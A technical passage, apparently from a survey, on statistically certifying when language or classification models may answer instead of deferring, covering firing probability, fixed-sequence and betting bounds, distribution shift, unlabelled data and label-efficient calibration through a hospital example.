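The firing probability, P(issued), is the chance that a certificate is issued. The chance that an issued certificate is wrong is at most δ divided by the firing probability, or 1 if that ratio exceeds 1. Balaji calls this result "validity by abstention". The table applies it to 1,000 hospitals that each draw their own calibration set, with δ = 10%.

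| Firing probability | Hospitals with a certificate | Wrong certificates the guarantee allows | Largest possible share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| 20% | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 10% | 100 | 100 | 100% |

The last row is possible. Suppose a model's base error rate is above the target. A procedure that ignores the calibration data, accepts every case with probability 10%, and otherwise defers every case is valid for δ = 10%, yet every certificate it issues is wrong. If it accepts every case without testing slightly less often, and runs a very strict test on the calibration data in some of the remaining draws, it can also come close to the limits in the other two rows.

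A procedure that uses its data properly can have the same problem. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* gives an example in which the model is wrong 40% of the time, its score is unrelated to its mistakes, and the target error is 20% with δ = 5%. A certificate requires 20 correct answers out of 20, which happens about once in 27,000 calibration sets, far less often than the 5% that δ allows. But whenever the model accepts anything, the selective error is 40%.

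Papers in other fields have noted the same limitation. *ProbeID* (2026), which checks whether a software tool is the one an AI agent expects, warns that a rule that rarely decides can be wrong in well over a fraction δ of the cases it does decide. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) makes the same distinction for certificates that rank language models.

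### Estimating the firing probability

For a single threshold fixed in advance, the probability of issuing a certificate has an exact formula, which *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses for planning. The user finds the largest number of errors with which the threshold still passes, then calculates the probability of getting that many errors or fewer at the true error rate. The same formula works for fixed-sequence testing, because that procedure issues a certificate exactly when its first test passes.

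In the earlier example with 120 cases, the first test covered 42 accepted cases and could pass with at most one error. The hospital doesn't know the true error rate at that threshold, but it can try several values for it.

| True error at the first threshold | Firing probability | Limit on the chance that a certificate is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 79% | 13% |
| 3% | 64% | 16% |
| 5% | 37% | 27% |
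| 8% | 14% | 71% |

The certificate in that example is fairly trustworthy if the model makes very few mistakes on its highest-scoring cases. If the true error on those cases is close to the 10% target, the guarantee gives the hospital little assurance about its certificate.

Balaji recommends treating the guarantee as uninformative about issued certificates when the firing probability is at or below δ. By that standard, the guarantee was uninformative for 15 of the 21 model-signal pairs in the maths experiments when the target was three quarters of the base error rate.

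### Wrong certificates in a simulation

The δ/P limit describes the worst case. To find out how often issued certificates are actually wrong, Balaji simulated scores from two normal distributions, so the true error at every threshold was known. The procedure was the same as in the maths experiments. Each row of the table covers 20,000 calibration sets. The last column shows how far the true error exceeded its target in the median wrong certificate, as a percentage of the target.

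| Base error rate | AUC | Labels | Target | Firing probability | Wrong, all draws | Wrong, issued certificates | Median overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.82 | 154 | 12% | 56% | 0.14% | 0.3% | 6% |
| 16% | 0.82 | 154 | 8% | 8.9% | 0.19% | 2.1% | 4% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 12% | 11% | 0.18% | 1.6% | 4% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 8% | 0.5% | 0.26% | 52% | 12% |
| 22% | 0.76 | 78 | 16.5% | 12% | 0.20% | 1.7% | 7% |
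| 22% | 0.76 | 78 | 11% | 0.4% | 0.25% | 69% | 11% |
| 9% | 0.66 | 153 | 6.8% | 1.9% | 0.27% | 15% | 12% |

Over all draws, the procedure issued a wrong certificate less than 0.3% of the time, while δ allows 10%. Among issued certificates, the share that was wrong ranged from 0.3% to 69%, and it was high only when the procedure almost never issued one. When the probability of issuing a certificate was around 10%, only about 2% of issued certificates were wrong, although the guarantee would allow nearly all of them to be. The actual error rates are far below the worst case because the Bonferroni correction makes the procedure much more cautious than it needs to be.

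The wrong certificates usually missed their targets by a small margin. A median overshoot of 12% on an 8% target means a true error of about 9%. In the worst tenth of wrong certificates, the error was at least 13–28% above the target, depending on the setting. Balaji also ran an eighth setting, with a base error rate of 9% and a target of half that rate. The procedure issued two certificates in 20,000 draws there, and in both cases the true error was more than 50% above the target.

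The fourth row shows why rare certificates are so often wrong. With an 8% target and 20 thresholds, a certificate needs at least 64 accepted cases, or 42% of the calibration set, even if the model makes no errors on them. In the simulated population, the true error is about 7% at that acceptance rate and exceeds 8% when the model accepts around half of the cases. The thresholds that can pass therefore have true error rates just below or just above the target. Each is likely to pass only if the calibration set happens to contain unusually few errors, and this helps the unsafe thresholds almost as much as the safe ones. The procedure then keeps the lowest threshold that passes, which favours the unsafe ones.

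### Why this doesn't contradict the guarantee

In the fourth row, the procedure issued about 100 certificates in 20,000 draws, and 52 of them were wrong. This is well within the guarantee, which allows up to 2,000 wrong results across all 20,000 draws, including the roughly 19,900 that ended in full deferral. But a hospital with a certificate knows that its draw was one of the roughly 100 that produced one, so the chance that its threshold is unsafe is about half.

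Similarly, a screening test for a rare disease can give few false alarms overall, yet most of its positive results can be false because so few people have the disease.

No distribution-free procedure can usefully limit the chance that an issued certificate is wrong. If a model's base error rate is above α and its score is uninformative, every threshold is unsafe, so every certificate for that model is wrong. Any procedure that sometimes certifies good models will occasionally certify this model too, because a long enough run of lucky answers can make this model's calibration set look exactly like a good model's.

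If full deferral counts as zero error, averaging over all draws makes a procedure that almost always defers look very safe. Balaji therefore measures error only over the draws that produced a certificate.

### Groups missing from the calibration set

So far, the future cases have come from the same population as the calibration cases. Zhou and Wang tested what happens when the populations differ. They simulated six groups with base error rates from 5% to 45%. The groups' scores also differed in level and in how well they separated right from wrong answers. In one version, they mixed all six groups into both the calibration and test sets. In the other, they calibrated on three groups and tested on the remaining three. They repeated each version 100 times with δ = 10%.

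| Bound | Target | Trials over the target, groups mixed | Trials over the target, new groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 5% | 0% | 11% |
| Exact | 10% | 0% | 27% |
| Exact | 20% | 1% | 30% |
| Betting | 10% | 0% | 16% |
| Betting | 20% | 1% | 29% |

Between 9% and 30% of the trials with new groups exceeded the target, across both bounds and all three targets. Both versions used the same bounds and the same simulated groups, so the change of groups caused the failures. The failure rates stayed close to the allowed 10% at the 5% target, but were mostly well above 10% at the higher targets.

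On real data, failures were less frequent for images than for sounds. Zhou and Wang calibrated an image detector on real photographs and the output of four image generators, then tested it on three other generators. With the exact bound and a 20% target, the error exceeded the target in 6% of trials, which is within δ. For recordings of factory machines, with whole machine types held out and a 40% target, the error exceeded the target in 18–26% of trials for three of the four scores.

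Most of these failures came from a few difficult groups. With the image detector and a 20% target, Zhou and Wang found no failures when the test set contained at most one of the three hardest generators. The failure rate was 21% with two of them and 100% with all three. For the machine sounds, valves, one of the seven machine types, accounted for essentially all of the failures. At the 40% target, 63% of trials with valves in the test set failed, and no trials without valves did.

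A certificate from pooled data limits the average error over the mix of groups in the calibration set. It can therefore be correct while one group has a much higher error, and it can stop being correct if that group becomes more common, for example when a larger share of a hospital's patients are seriously ill.

### Moving a threshold to a new task

Balaji applied thresholds certified on school maths problems to science, common-sense and logic questions, using the same models and scores. The target was each model's base error rate on the maths problems. This gave 72 combinations of model, score and new task. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 combinations where the new task was harder for the model than the maths problems, and in none of the 27 where it was easier.

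The thresholds had almost stopped filtering out errors. In the median combination, the error rate among accepted answers was 94% of the model's base error rate on the new task, so accepting every answer would have been nearly as accurate. Whether a threshold met its target depended mostly on the difficulty of the new task.

Kotte found a similar result when moving thresholds between datasets of the same kind, such as from finding names in news articles to finding them in other text. With a 10% target, 14 of 16 transfers exceeded the limit. But the base error rate on the new datasets was 40–84%, so any rule that met the target would have had to defer at least 33–82% of cases, depending on the dataset. The experiment shows that a threshold doesn't adjust to a much harder task, but it gives little information about smaller changes.

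Kotte also tried a method that adjusts the threshold after each new case, using the observed error on the cases it accepts. It failed on 14 of the 16 transfers at all seven adjustment speeds. A monitor that receives the true answer for every case, including the deferred ones, never exceeded the limit on the same 16 transfers. On easier data or with a looser target, it still accepted 65–97% of cases. Kotte proved that if the data can change in any way, no procedure that sometimes accepts a case, but receives true answers only for accepted cases, can guarantee the limit.

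In a hospital, doctors examine the deferred patients anyway, so the missing outcomes are for patients the model cleared. To use this kind of monitor, the hospital would have to follow up those patients too.

### Choosing the best of several answers

A change in how people use the model can also invalidate a certificate, even when the questions stay the same. A common technique is to generate several answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score. Balaji calibrated thresholds on single answers and then applied them to the best of up to 32. Each question then has up to 32 chances to produce a wrong answer with an unusually high score, so more wrong answers can pass the threshold.

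The experiment used two models and, for the main results, two scores.

| Model and score | Target | Error among accepted answers, one answer | Error among accepted answers, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 10% | 9% | 15% |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence | 10% | 8% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, confidence | 16% | 15% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 16% | 11% | 11% |

These errors are averages over the draws that produced a certificate, which were only 3–14% of all draws. The test error exceeded the target in at most 5.6% of all draws, below the 10% that δ would normally allow. Someone auditing the overall failure rate would therefore have found nothing wrong, even though three of the four combinations had an average error above the target in the draws that produced a certificate.

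Calibrating on answers chosen in the same way restores the guarantee, but it led to more deferrals in most cases. At 32 answers per question, the average acceptance rate fell to 0.5% or less for three of the four combinations. For the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, it rose from 9% to 22%. In that case, the selection lowered the model's base error rate from above the target to 12%, which is below the target.

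### A separate threshold for each group

A cautious hospital might handle differences between groups by choosing a threshold for each group and applying the strictest one to everyone. Zhou and Wang tested this on their simulated groups, dividing δ equally among the three calibration groups. With the exact bound, the share of trials that exceeded the target fell from 11–30% to 0–7%. The method still has no formal guarantee, because a new group may be harder than any of the calibration groups.

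The drawback was that the system went back to deferring most cases. At a 10% target, the average acceptance rate fell from 62% to 2%. At a 20% target, it fell from 90% to 28%. For the image detector at a 40% target, it fell from 70% to 3%.

The number of labels explains much of this. Each group had 200 calibration cases, and the method treated every case as a possible threshold. After dividing δ among three groups and 200 thresholds, the exact bound needs

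ln(3 × 200/0.10) / (−ln 0.9) ≈ 83

accepted cases without an error at the 10% target. The requirement is the same for the pooled calibration set of 600 cases, but there the 83 cases can come from whichever groups are easiest. With separate thresholds, each group has to supply 83 from its own 200. In a group with a 45% base error rate, only about 110 of the 200 answers are correct, so the score would have to place 83 of them above every wrong answer. The strictest threshold applies to everyone, so one group without a certificate leads to full deferral for all of them.

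Certifying each group separately, with its own threshold, keeps the worst group from determining the threshold for the others, but it still takes many labels. Priye and colleagues calculated how many accepted cases each group needs for an 80% chance of a certificate, with a 10% target and a 5% chance that any of the certificates is wrong.

| Groups | True error in each group | Accepted cases needed per group | Total |
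|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 | 22,500 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 | 670,350 |

Going from one group to 50 multiplies the number of labels required per group by only 2.5, but the total grows much more because each group requires its own labels. As with a single group, the requirement increases most when the true error is close to the target.

### What to report about a certified system

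Zhou and Wang recommend that any report name the bound, give δ and describe how the researchers split the data. Researchers who test on new groups should also run a test with the groups mixed at random, to separate the effect of the new groups from coding errors. Balaji also recommends reporting the firing probability next to the acceptance rate. According to Tan, the guarantee applies only to a declared population and a fixed version of the model, so the report should include both, along with the source of the labels, the observed acceptance rate and the plan for detecting changes in the population.

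For the hospital with 120 labelled cases, a report might look like this. The 1,000 later patients are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Error covered by the limit | Selective error |
| Target and failure probability | α = 10%, δ = 10% |
| Method | Exact bound; fixed-sequence testing of 20 preset thresholds, starting at the first that accepts at least 38 cases |
| Calibration set | 120 cases, base error rate 20% |
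| Result at the chosen threshold | 66 accepted, 3 errors |
| Firing probability | About 64% if the true error at the first threshold is 3%, and 37% if it is 5% |
| Limit on the chance that this certificate is wrong | 16% or 27%, under the same two assumptions |
| Acceptance rate after calibration | 550 of the next 1,000 patients, so at least 51% with 90% confidence |
| Where the certificate applies | This hospital's patients, this version of the model, one answer per case |
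| Source of the labels | Specialist diagnosis |
| Checks after deployment | Follow-up of a random sample of cleared patients |
| When to recalibrate | After any change to the model, the way staff use it or the mix of patients |

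## Getting more automation from the same labels

The hospital with 120 labelled cases avoided deferring every case by planning where its tests would start. It might clear more patients, without loosening the guarantee, by trying a different bound, borrowing data from elsewhere, improving the score or choosing more carefully which cases to label.

### The best bound for right-or-wrong errors

For a single threshold, the exact binomial test leaves almost no room for improvement. Suppose the threshold accepts k cases, and compare a true error of α with some lower rate R. Seeing e errors is

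(R/α)ᵉ × ((1 − R)/(1 − α))ᵏ⁻ᵉ

times as likely under R as under α. Each extra error lowers this ratio, whatever the value of R. According to a standard result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test at a given false-alarm rate certifies the results with the highest ratios. These are the results with the fewest errors, which the exact test certifies too. The order of the errors carries no information, because once the number of errors is known, every order is equally likely at any error rate.

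The result covers only non-randomised tests, which leaves room for a small improvement. Errors come in whole numbers, so the exact test rarely uses all of δ. With 42 accepted cases and α = δ = 10%, it allows one error, which gives a false-certification probability of at most 6.8%. A randomised test could use the rest of δ by also certifying with a probability of about one quarter when there are two errors, but few hospitals would want to clear patients on the basis of a random draw.

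Basu (2026) concludes instead, in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, that betting bounds are provably tighter than the exact bound. This can't be true in general for right-or-wrong errors, and Basu's own results are mixed. The paper compares nine kinds of bound for deciding when a small classifier can answer a request without a larger language model. Across four datasets and six targets, betting accepted more cases than the exact bound in nine of the 24 combinations, fewer in six, and tied in nine. The largest gap was at a 1% target, where the exact bound accepted 48.5% of requests and betting accepted 6%.

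Each of these results comes from one split of the data and one order of the cases. A betting test's result depends on that order, so the test can beat the exact test by luck. Balaji's comparison, in which betting never beat the exact bound, is stronger evidence because it averages over 1,000 calibration draws.

### When betting helps

The exact test doesn't apply to graded losses. For example, a hospital might count a missed stroke as 1 and a missed minor illness as 0.1, or a model that extracts data from a form might get only some of the fields right. Such losses often vary less than right-or-wrong errors with the same average. In Kotte's data-extraction task, the average loss was 0.033 and the variance was 0.007, about a fifth of what it would be if every answer were entirely right or wrong. A betting test can take advantage of the lower variance, because its wealth grows steadily when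 losses stay a little below the target.

Kotte found that betting helped most when labels were scarce. With 10% of the data for calibration, betting certified 4.2% of configurations, compared with 1.9% for the Bernstein bound and 1.1% for simple Hoeffding. With 25%, it did better than simple Hoeffding did with 70%.

For some graded losses, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound may be a better choice than betting. Pooled over repeated splits of Kotte's data, it issued 479 certificates and betting issued 409. Kotte's betting test was stricter than necessary because it processed the cases in 22 different orders and used the lowest final wealth. A hospital with graded losses could compare the two bounds on development data, but it would have to pick one before calibrating.

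### Starting the tests above the floor

The order of the tests matters more than the bound. Balaji's floor-started procedure is a form of fixed-sequence testing in which the hospital fixes the entire test plan before it sees the calibration data.

1. Use the scores of training cases to set 50 thresholds, which accept 2%, 4% and so on up to 100% of them. Each training case gets its score from a version of the scorer that was not trained on it, since scores on familiar cases are too optimistic.
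2. Calculate the certification floor for a single threshold, which is 22 accepted cases at α = δ = 10%.
3. Choose a multiple c of the floor. Start at the highest threshold expected to accept at least c times the floor.
4. Count the accepted calibration cases and the errors among them, and compare the exact p-value with the full δ.
5. If the test passes, move to the next lower threshold. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed. If the first test fails, defer every case.

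The choice of c is a compromise. The table applies five values to the 120-case example, keeping its 20 thresholds.

| c | Minimum accepted at the start | First test | p-value | Cases accepted in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 24 accepted, 1 error | 0.292 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 33 | 36 accepted, 1 error | 0.113 | 0 |
| 2 | 44 | 48 accepted, 1 error | 0.040 | 66 |
| 3 | 66 | 66 accepted, 3 errors | 0.093 | 66 |
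| 4 | 88 | 90 accepted, 9 errors | 0.588 | 0 |

A starting point that is too low leaves too little evidence to pass the test after one error, while one that is too high includes cases the model often gets wrong. Balaji chooses the starting point, c, by simulation, using the training data's AUC and base error rate and the planned number of labels. The simulation assumes that scores are normally distributed. If they aren't, the hospital may choose a poor starting point and accept fewer cases, but the guarantee still holds.

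The proof uses the usual argument for fixed-sequence testing. The thresholds, their order and the starting point depend only on the training data and n, so each hypothesis is fixed in advance. The procedure can therefore return an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

Balaji found that this procedure accepted more cases than the Bonferroni version on each of the same 21 model-signal pairs, at all three targets.

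| Target | Average acceptance rate, Bonferroni | Average acceptance rate, floor start | Firing probability, Bonferroni | Firing probability, floor start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base error rate | 21% | 39% | 33% | 50% |
| Three quarters of it | 5% | 16% | 10% | 28% |
| Half of it | 0.4% | 3% | 1% | 7% |

At three quarters of the base error rate, testing only the starting threshold gave an average acceptance rate of 10%, and continuing to lower thresholds raised it to 16%. The firing probability was 28% in both cases because it depends only on the first test. Keeping the Bonferroni correction but cutting the number of thresholds from 20 to five raised the acceptance rate only from 5% to 7%.

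The extra certificates come partly from using more of the error allowance. In Balaji's simulations, the Bonferroni version returned an unsafe threshold in at most 0.3% of draws, and the floor-started version did so in up to 5.5%, still within the allowed δ = 10%. The table shows how this affects the certificates the hospital would receive.

| Base error rate | AUC | Labels | Target | Firing probability, Bonferroni | Firing probability, floor start | Issued certificates wrong, Bonferroni | Issued certificates wrong, floor start |
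|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.82 | 154 | 12% | 56% | 85% | 0.3% | 6% |
| 16% | 0.82 | 154 | 8% | 9% | 49% | 2% | 8% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 12% | 11% | 40% | 2% | 10% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 8% | 0.5% | 12% | 52% | 18% |
| 22% | 0.76 | 78 | 16.5% | 12% | 40% | 2% | 11% |
| 9% | 0.66 | 153 | 6.8% | 2% | 14% | 15% | 16% |

In most settings, a certificate from the floor-started procedure is more likely to be wrong than one from the Bonferroni version. The exception is the fourth row, where the Bonferroni version almost never issued a certificate. A hospital that wants more than the formal guarantee might reasonably keep the stricter Bonferroni version, although it would then more often have to defer every case.

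The simulation used to choose c also predicts the firing probability before anyone labels a calibration case. For the 21 pairs at three quarters of the base error rate, the prediction was off by 10 percentage points on average. That is a large error relative to the average firing probability of 28%, but the predictions ranked the pairs fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.70.

### Borrowing from another dataset

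Another hospital may have thousands of labelled cases. Basu's transfer-informed betting uses such a source to set the stakes in a betting test.

An ordinary betting test sets its first stakes without data on the model's error rate. Basu's version starts with a guess of 50%, so at a 10% target it first bets that errors are common and loses 5% of its wealth if the first answer is correct. If the source data show an error rate of 3%, the transfer version bets that errors are rare and gains 5% from the same answer. The source data count as much as 50 target cases, so their influence falls to half after 50 target labels and to about a quarter after 134.

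Basu tested the method on 280 requests to AI assistants, using 134 for calibration and 146 for testing. The source was a set of 1,102 similar requests. The table shows acceptance rates at δ = 10%. All four methods test thresholds in a fixed sequence.

| Target joint error | Simple Hoeffding | Exact | Ordinary betting | Transfer-informed betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
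| 10% | 3.4% | 18.5% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| 15% | 18.5% | 23.3% | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| 20% | 26.0% | 32.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |

Basu highlights the improvement from 3.4% to 18.5% at the 10% target, but the exact bound achieves the same improvement without source data. Transfer improved on ordinary betting only at the 5% target, where the difference was two of the 146 test requests.

These are also limits on joint error. At an acceptance rate of 18.5%, a joint error limit of 10% allows a selective error of up to 54%, which is higher than the classifier's base error rate of about 44%. The accepted requests were probably much safer than that, although the 10% certificate doesn't guarantee it. At the same acceptance rate, simple Hoeffding had an observed joint error of 2.1%, or about one wrong answer in nine accepted.

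Transfer-informed betting assumes that the target cases are independent draws from one population. The source must be fixed before calibration but need not resemble the target. Basu's published proof reverses an inequality in the null hypothesis, but the guarantee can be recovered. When the error rate being tested is the true one, the average multiplier is exactly 1 for any stake, so a misleading source can waste labels on bad bets but can't make a false certificate more likely than δ. Basu also says that with a matching source the method never gives a looser bound than ordinary betting. That can't hold for every calibration set, because a test that bets heavily on correct answers loses more if the first answer is wrong.

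The guarantee must hold for any source, even a misleading one, so the method can't need fewer cases than the certification floor. Basu's version needs more than the floor because it caps the stakes at one half. At α = δ = 10%, it needs at least 48 cases without an error.

Another of Basu's transfer bounds certified a 1% joint error with 134 labels, although that target requires at least 230. The bound has a free parameter, and the method picks the value that makes the bound lowest. If the model has made no errors, even on only a few cases, a large enough value brings the bound as close to zero as desired, so a hospital should not rely on this bound.

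### Adding unlabelled cases

A hospital usually has many more patient records than specialist labels. Prediction-powered inference fills in the missing labels with a second model and uses the real labels to correct for its mistakes. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, apply the idea to RCPS. Their estimate of the error rate is

average loss on the unlabelled cases, using the filled-in labels
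\+ average of (true loss − loss with filled-in label) on the labelled cases

The second line corrects the bias in the first, so the estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor. With N unlabelled and n labelled cases, its variance is

Var(filled-in loss)/N + Var(true loss − filled-in loss)/n

Using only the labels gives a variance of Var(true loss)/n. When N is large, the first term almost disappears, and the method helps if the filled-in losses are close to the true ones.

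When answers are either right or wrong and labels are few, Einbinder and colleagues recommend a simpler version. It calculates one exact upper limit for the errors the second model flags in the unlabelled cases and another for the errors it misses in the labelled ones. δ is split between the two limits, and their sum is an upper limit on the true error.

Suppose the hospital has 120 labelled cases and 5,000 unlabelled ones, and wants a joint error of at most 10%. At some threshold, the labelled set contains eight accepted errors. The ordinary exact bound allows at most seven, so the threshold fails. The second model flags 7% of the unlabelled cases as accepted errors and catches all eight of the labelled ones. With a failure probability of 1% for the upper limit on the share of cases flagged, and 9% for the upper limit on the share that are accepted errors the second model misses, the limits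 are 7.9% and 2.0%. They add up to 9.9%, so the threshold passes. If the second model had missed one of the eight errors, the total would have been 11.2% and the threshold would have failed.

The second model needs information that the first one lacks. If the hospital filled in the labels with the same model that clears patients, every cleared patient would be labelled low-risk. The unlabelled cases would then show no errors, and the correction would have to account for every actual error. The hospital would again be relying only on its 120 labels, but with a slightly smaller δ.

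Einbinder and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, filling in labels with a classifier that was right about 81% of the time. The target was to miss the true label at most 15% of the time, with δ = 10%. The version for right-or-wrong errors did best when labels were scarce, and its results varied less when the filled-in labels were more accurate. A version based on a normal approximation appeared to do even better, but with 130 labels it missed the target in 18% of trials. Treating the filled-in labels as real also failed, because it made the model look more accurate than it was.

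In a second experiment, a language model classified film reviews and could stop reading early if this reduced accuracy only slightly. With 300 labels and 50,000 unlabelled reviews, the version for right-or-wrong errors usually let the model stop earlier than the labels alone did. With 4,000 labels, this advantage disappeared, and a betting version did better, although it had never let the model stop early with 300 labels.

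Inaccurate filled-in labels don't break the guarantee, but they can make the bound looser than using the real labels alone. Unlabelled records from another hospital are more dangerous, because the correction measures the second model's mistakes on the first hospital's patients. If the second model misses more illnesses at the other hospital, or if illness is rarer there, the sum can understate the error. The method also can't go below the certification floor, because if the second model repeated the first one's mistakes, none of them would show up in the unlabelled cases.

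The same approach works for selective error if the hospital uses only the accepted cases in both sets. Einbinder and colleagues prove that RCPS doesn't need a monotone error when it tests a fixed list of settings in a fixed order, because it is then the same as fixed-sequence testing.

### Better ranking

A certificate needs a group of high-scoring cases with very few errors, and the score determines how large that group is. The error-free group at the top contains the cases that score above every wrong answer. The table gives this group's typical size in a calibration set of 154 cases with 25 errors, assuming normally distributed scores.

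| AUC | Correct answers above the highest-scoring error |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 |
| 0.66 | 12 |
| 0.71 | 16 |
| 0.76 | 23 |
| 0.82 | 34 |
| 0.90 | 59 |

At a 12% target and δ = 10%, certifying a single threshold requires at least about 18 accepted cases, and testing 20 thresholds with the Bonferroni correction raises that minimum to about 41. A threshold can be certified even if some accepted cases are errors, so a small error-free group doesn't rule out certification, but each error increases the number of accepted cases required.

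Balaji's budget curves show how automation depends on both the AUC and the number of labels. They use simulated scores, a base error rate of 16%, a 12% target and the floor-started procedure with c = 2. With an AUC of 0.76, the procedure issues a certificate in most draws once it has about 200 labels, and it accepts half the cases once it has about 500. With an AUC of 0.66, it accepts fewer than half even with 3,000 labels.

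With unlimited labels, the same normal distributions would allow acceptance rates of about 88% and 72%. The weaker score could support much more automation than the procedure certified with 3,000 labels. Part of the shortfall may come from keeping c at 2, which makes the sequence start with a small group even when thousands of labels are available. Still, a hospital with a few hundred labels and a score whose AUC is 0.66 would probably gain more from a better score than from doubling its calibration set.

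Better scores usually require more information or more computation. In Balaji's experiments, a probe trained on the models' internal states had an average AUC of 0.75, versus 0.65 for a combination of 119 features that people can interpret. With the target set at three quarters of the base error rate, the probe accepted about three times as many cases as the confidence signal. A hospital that buys access to a model through a text interface can't use such a probe.

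Having the model answer each question more than once can automate more cases with the same labels. Lee and colleagues measured how often different checks agree with right and wrong answers to maths problems. Solving the problem again gave the same answer for 80% of correct answers and 9% of wrong ones. When asked whether its answer was correct, the model said yes for 73% of correct answers and 54% of wrong ones. At a 1.5% target, rules based mainly on repeated solutions accepted 76% of answers on average, compared with 72% for the best alternative, a language model prompted to judge the answers. The model's own confidence ranked answers better than chance but did not produce a certificate at any target.

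The certificates in that study are weaker than they look because the 2,326 answers came from only 500 problems. Wrong answers to the same problem tend to occur together, so they provide less evidence than the binomial test assumes. When Lee and colleagues counted each problem once, every upper limit on the error rose, but the selected rules kept their advantage over a trained reward model.

Combining weak scores may not help much. Kotte trained a model to merge several confidence scores, and the AUC rose in 23 of 34 configurations, but the average gain across all 34 was only 0.004. The merged score certified no configurations beyond those the individual scores had already certified.

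### Why recalibrating the scores doesn't help

People often recalibrate unreliable confidence scores so that cases with a score of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. The usual methods, temperature scaling and Platt scaling, apply an increasing function to every score, which keeps the cases in the same order. If the hospital halves all its scores, a threshold of 0.40 accepts the same patients as 0.80 did before. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* proves that any strictly increasing function leaves the available combinations of acceptance rate and selective error unchanged.

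On school science questions, Platt scaling reduced the average gap between Gemma3-1B's stated confidence and its accuracy from 0.69 to 0.03. However, the model's AUC stayed at 0.52, and the procedure still deferred every question.

Isotonic regression, another recalibration method, can make things worse by giving the same value to cases that had different scores. In that study, it reduced the number of distinct confidence levels from about 20 to five on average, and sometimes to one, which leaves fewer thresholds to choose from. It also uses the labels to decide which levels to merge, so the guarantee doesn't hold for thresholds tested on the same labels.

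Basu suggests that recalibration makes more thresholds useful by spreading out scores that lie close together. This is true when the thresholds are evenly spaced on the score scale, as in Basu's experiments. Balaji's procedure gets the same benefit by spacing its thresholds by the share of cases they accept. Recalibration can improve the ranking of cases only if it uses information besides the score, for example by correcting each age group separately.

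### Labelling only the cases the test needs

Scoring a patient costs almost nothing compared with a specialist's diagnosis. The tests don't need labels for deferred cases, which don't count towards selective error and have zero loss for joint error. The hospital can therefore score all its calibration cases first, then label them from the highest score down.

In the 120-case example with c = 2, the tests began at 48 accepted cases and ended when the test at 72 failed. The procedure never used the labels of the 48 lowest-scoring cases, so the hospital could have obtained the same certificate by labeling only the other 72. Skipping those labels doesn't bias the tests, because the hospital still labels every case above each threshold it tests. But the hospital could no longer estimate the base error rate, which requires some labels from low-scoring cases.

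Alternatively, the hospital could choose a single threshold in advance and use all 120 labels on patients who score above it. If the threshold accepts 55% of patients, the hospital would need to score about 218 patients to find those 120. With a true selective error of 5%, the threshold would have a 75% chance of being certified. If the hospital instead labelled 120 patients at random, only about 66 would be above the threshold, and the chance of certification would be 58%.

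*Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) develops a more general form of selective labelling. The method uses each case's features to decide whether to request a label, and uses model predictions to reduce the number of labels further. Its guarantee requires a monotone risk, as Einbinder and colleagues note, so it suits joint error better than selective error.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient

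The exact test's guarantee holds only for a sample size fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover a hospital that tests after each batch of labels and stops at the first pass. Suppose α = δ = 10% and the hospital tests one threshold after 22, 38 and 52 accepted cases, the smallest numbers that can pass with zero, one and two errors. If the true error rate is 10%, the chance that at least one of the tests passes is 17%.

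A betting test avoids the problem because it limits the chance of certifying an unsafe threshold no matter how often the hospital checks the data. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to a whole sequence of thresholds, updated as the calibration set grows.

Adaptive Learn-then-Test applies it to many settings at once. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes the method as keeping a separate wealth for each setting, choosing which settings to test in each round, and then correcting for multiple tests. *Conformal Calibration* (2025) explains that the method can drop poor settings early and concentrate on promising ones. This saves a lot of testing when each setting needs its own resource-intensive trial, as in wireless networks. It saves less for deferral thresholds, because one labelled case provides evidence about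 every threshold that accepts it.

Even for a single threshold, stopping early saves few labels on average. With a true error of 5%, a 10% target and δ = 5%, a fixed-size exact test needs 179 accepted cases for an 80% chance of a certificate. A gambler who knew the true error and chose the stake that makes wealth grow fastest would also need about 179 cases on average, and one who had to learn the error rate would usually need more. But with betting, the hospital doesn't have to guess the right sample size, and it can keep labelling after an unlucky start. If the threshold is unsafe, the wealth will probably never reach 1/δ, so the hospital also needs a limit on how many cases it will label.

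## Weaker guarantees that need fewer labels

Every method in the previous section limits the chance of an unsafe threshold to δ, so none can certify a 10% selective error with fewer than 22 accepted cases at δ = 10%. A hospital with fewer cases can still get a weaker guarantee. One kind limits the error averaged over calibration sets. Another limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of wrong answers among the cases accepted from a batch.

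### How far one hospital can exceed an average limit

CRC's guarantee on joint error is the simplest example. At a 10% target, CRC can accept cases after only nine labels, provided none of the nine is an accepted error. Suppose many hospitals each label nine cases. At the threshold where the true joint error is 20%, each hospital has a 0.8⁹, or 13%, chance of having no accepted errors among its nine cases. When that happens, CRC sets the hospital's threshold at least that low, so about one hospital in eight has at least twice the error it aimed for.

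The table repeats the calculation for larger calibration sets, assuming continuous scores and a base error rate above 20%. The average joint error is 10% in every row.

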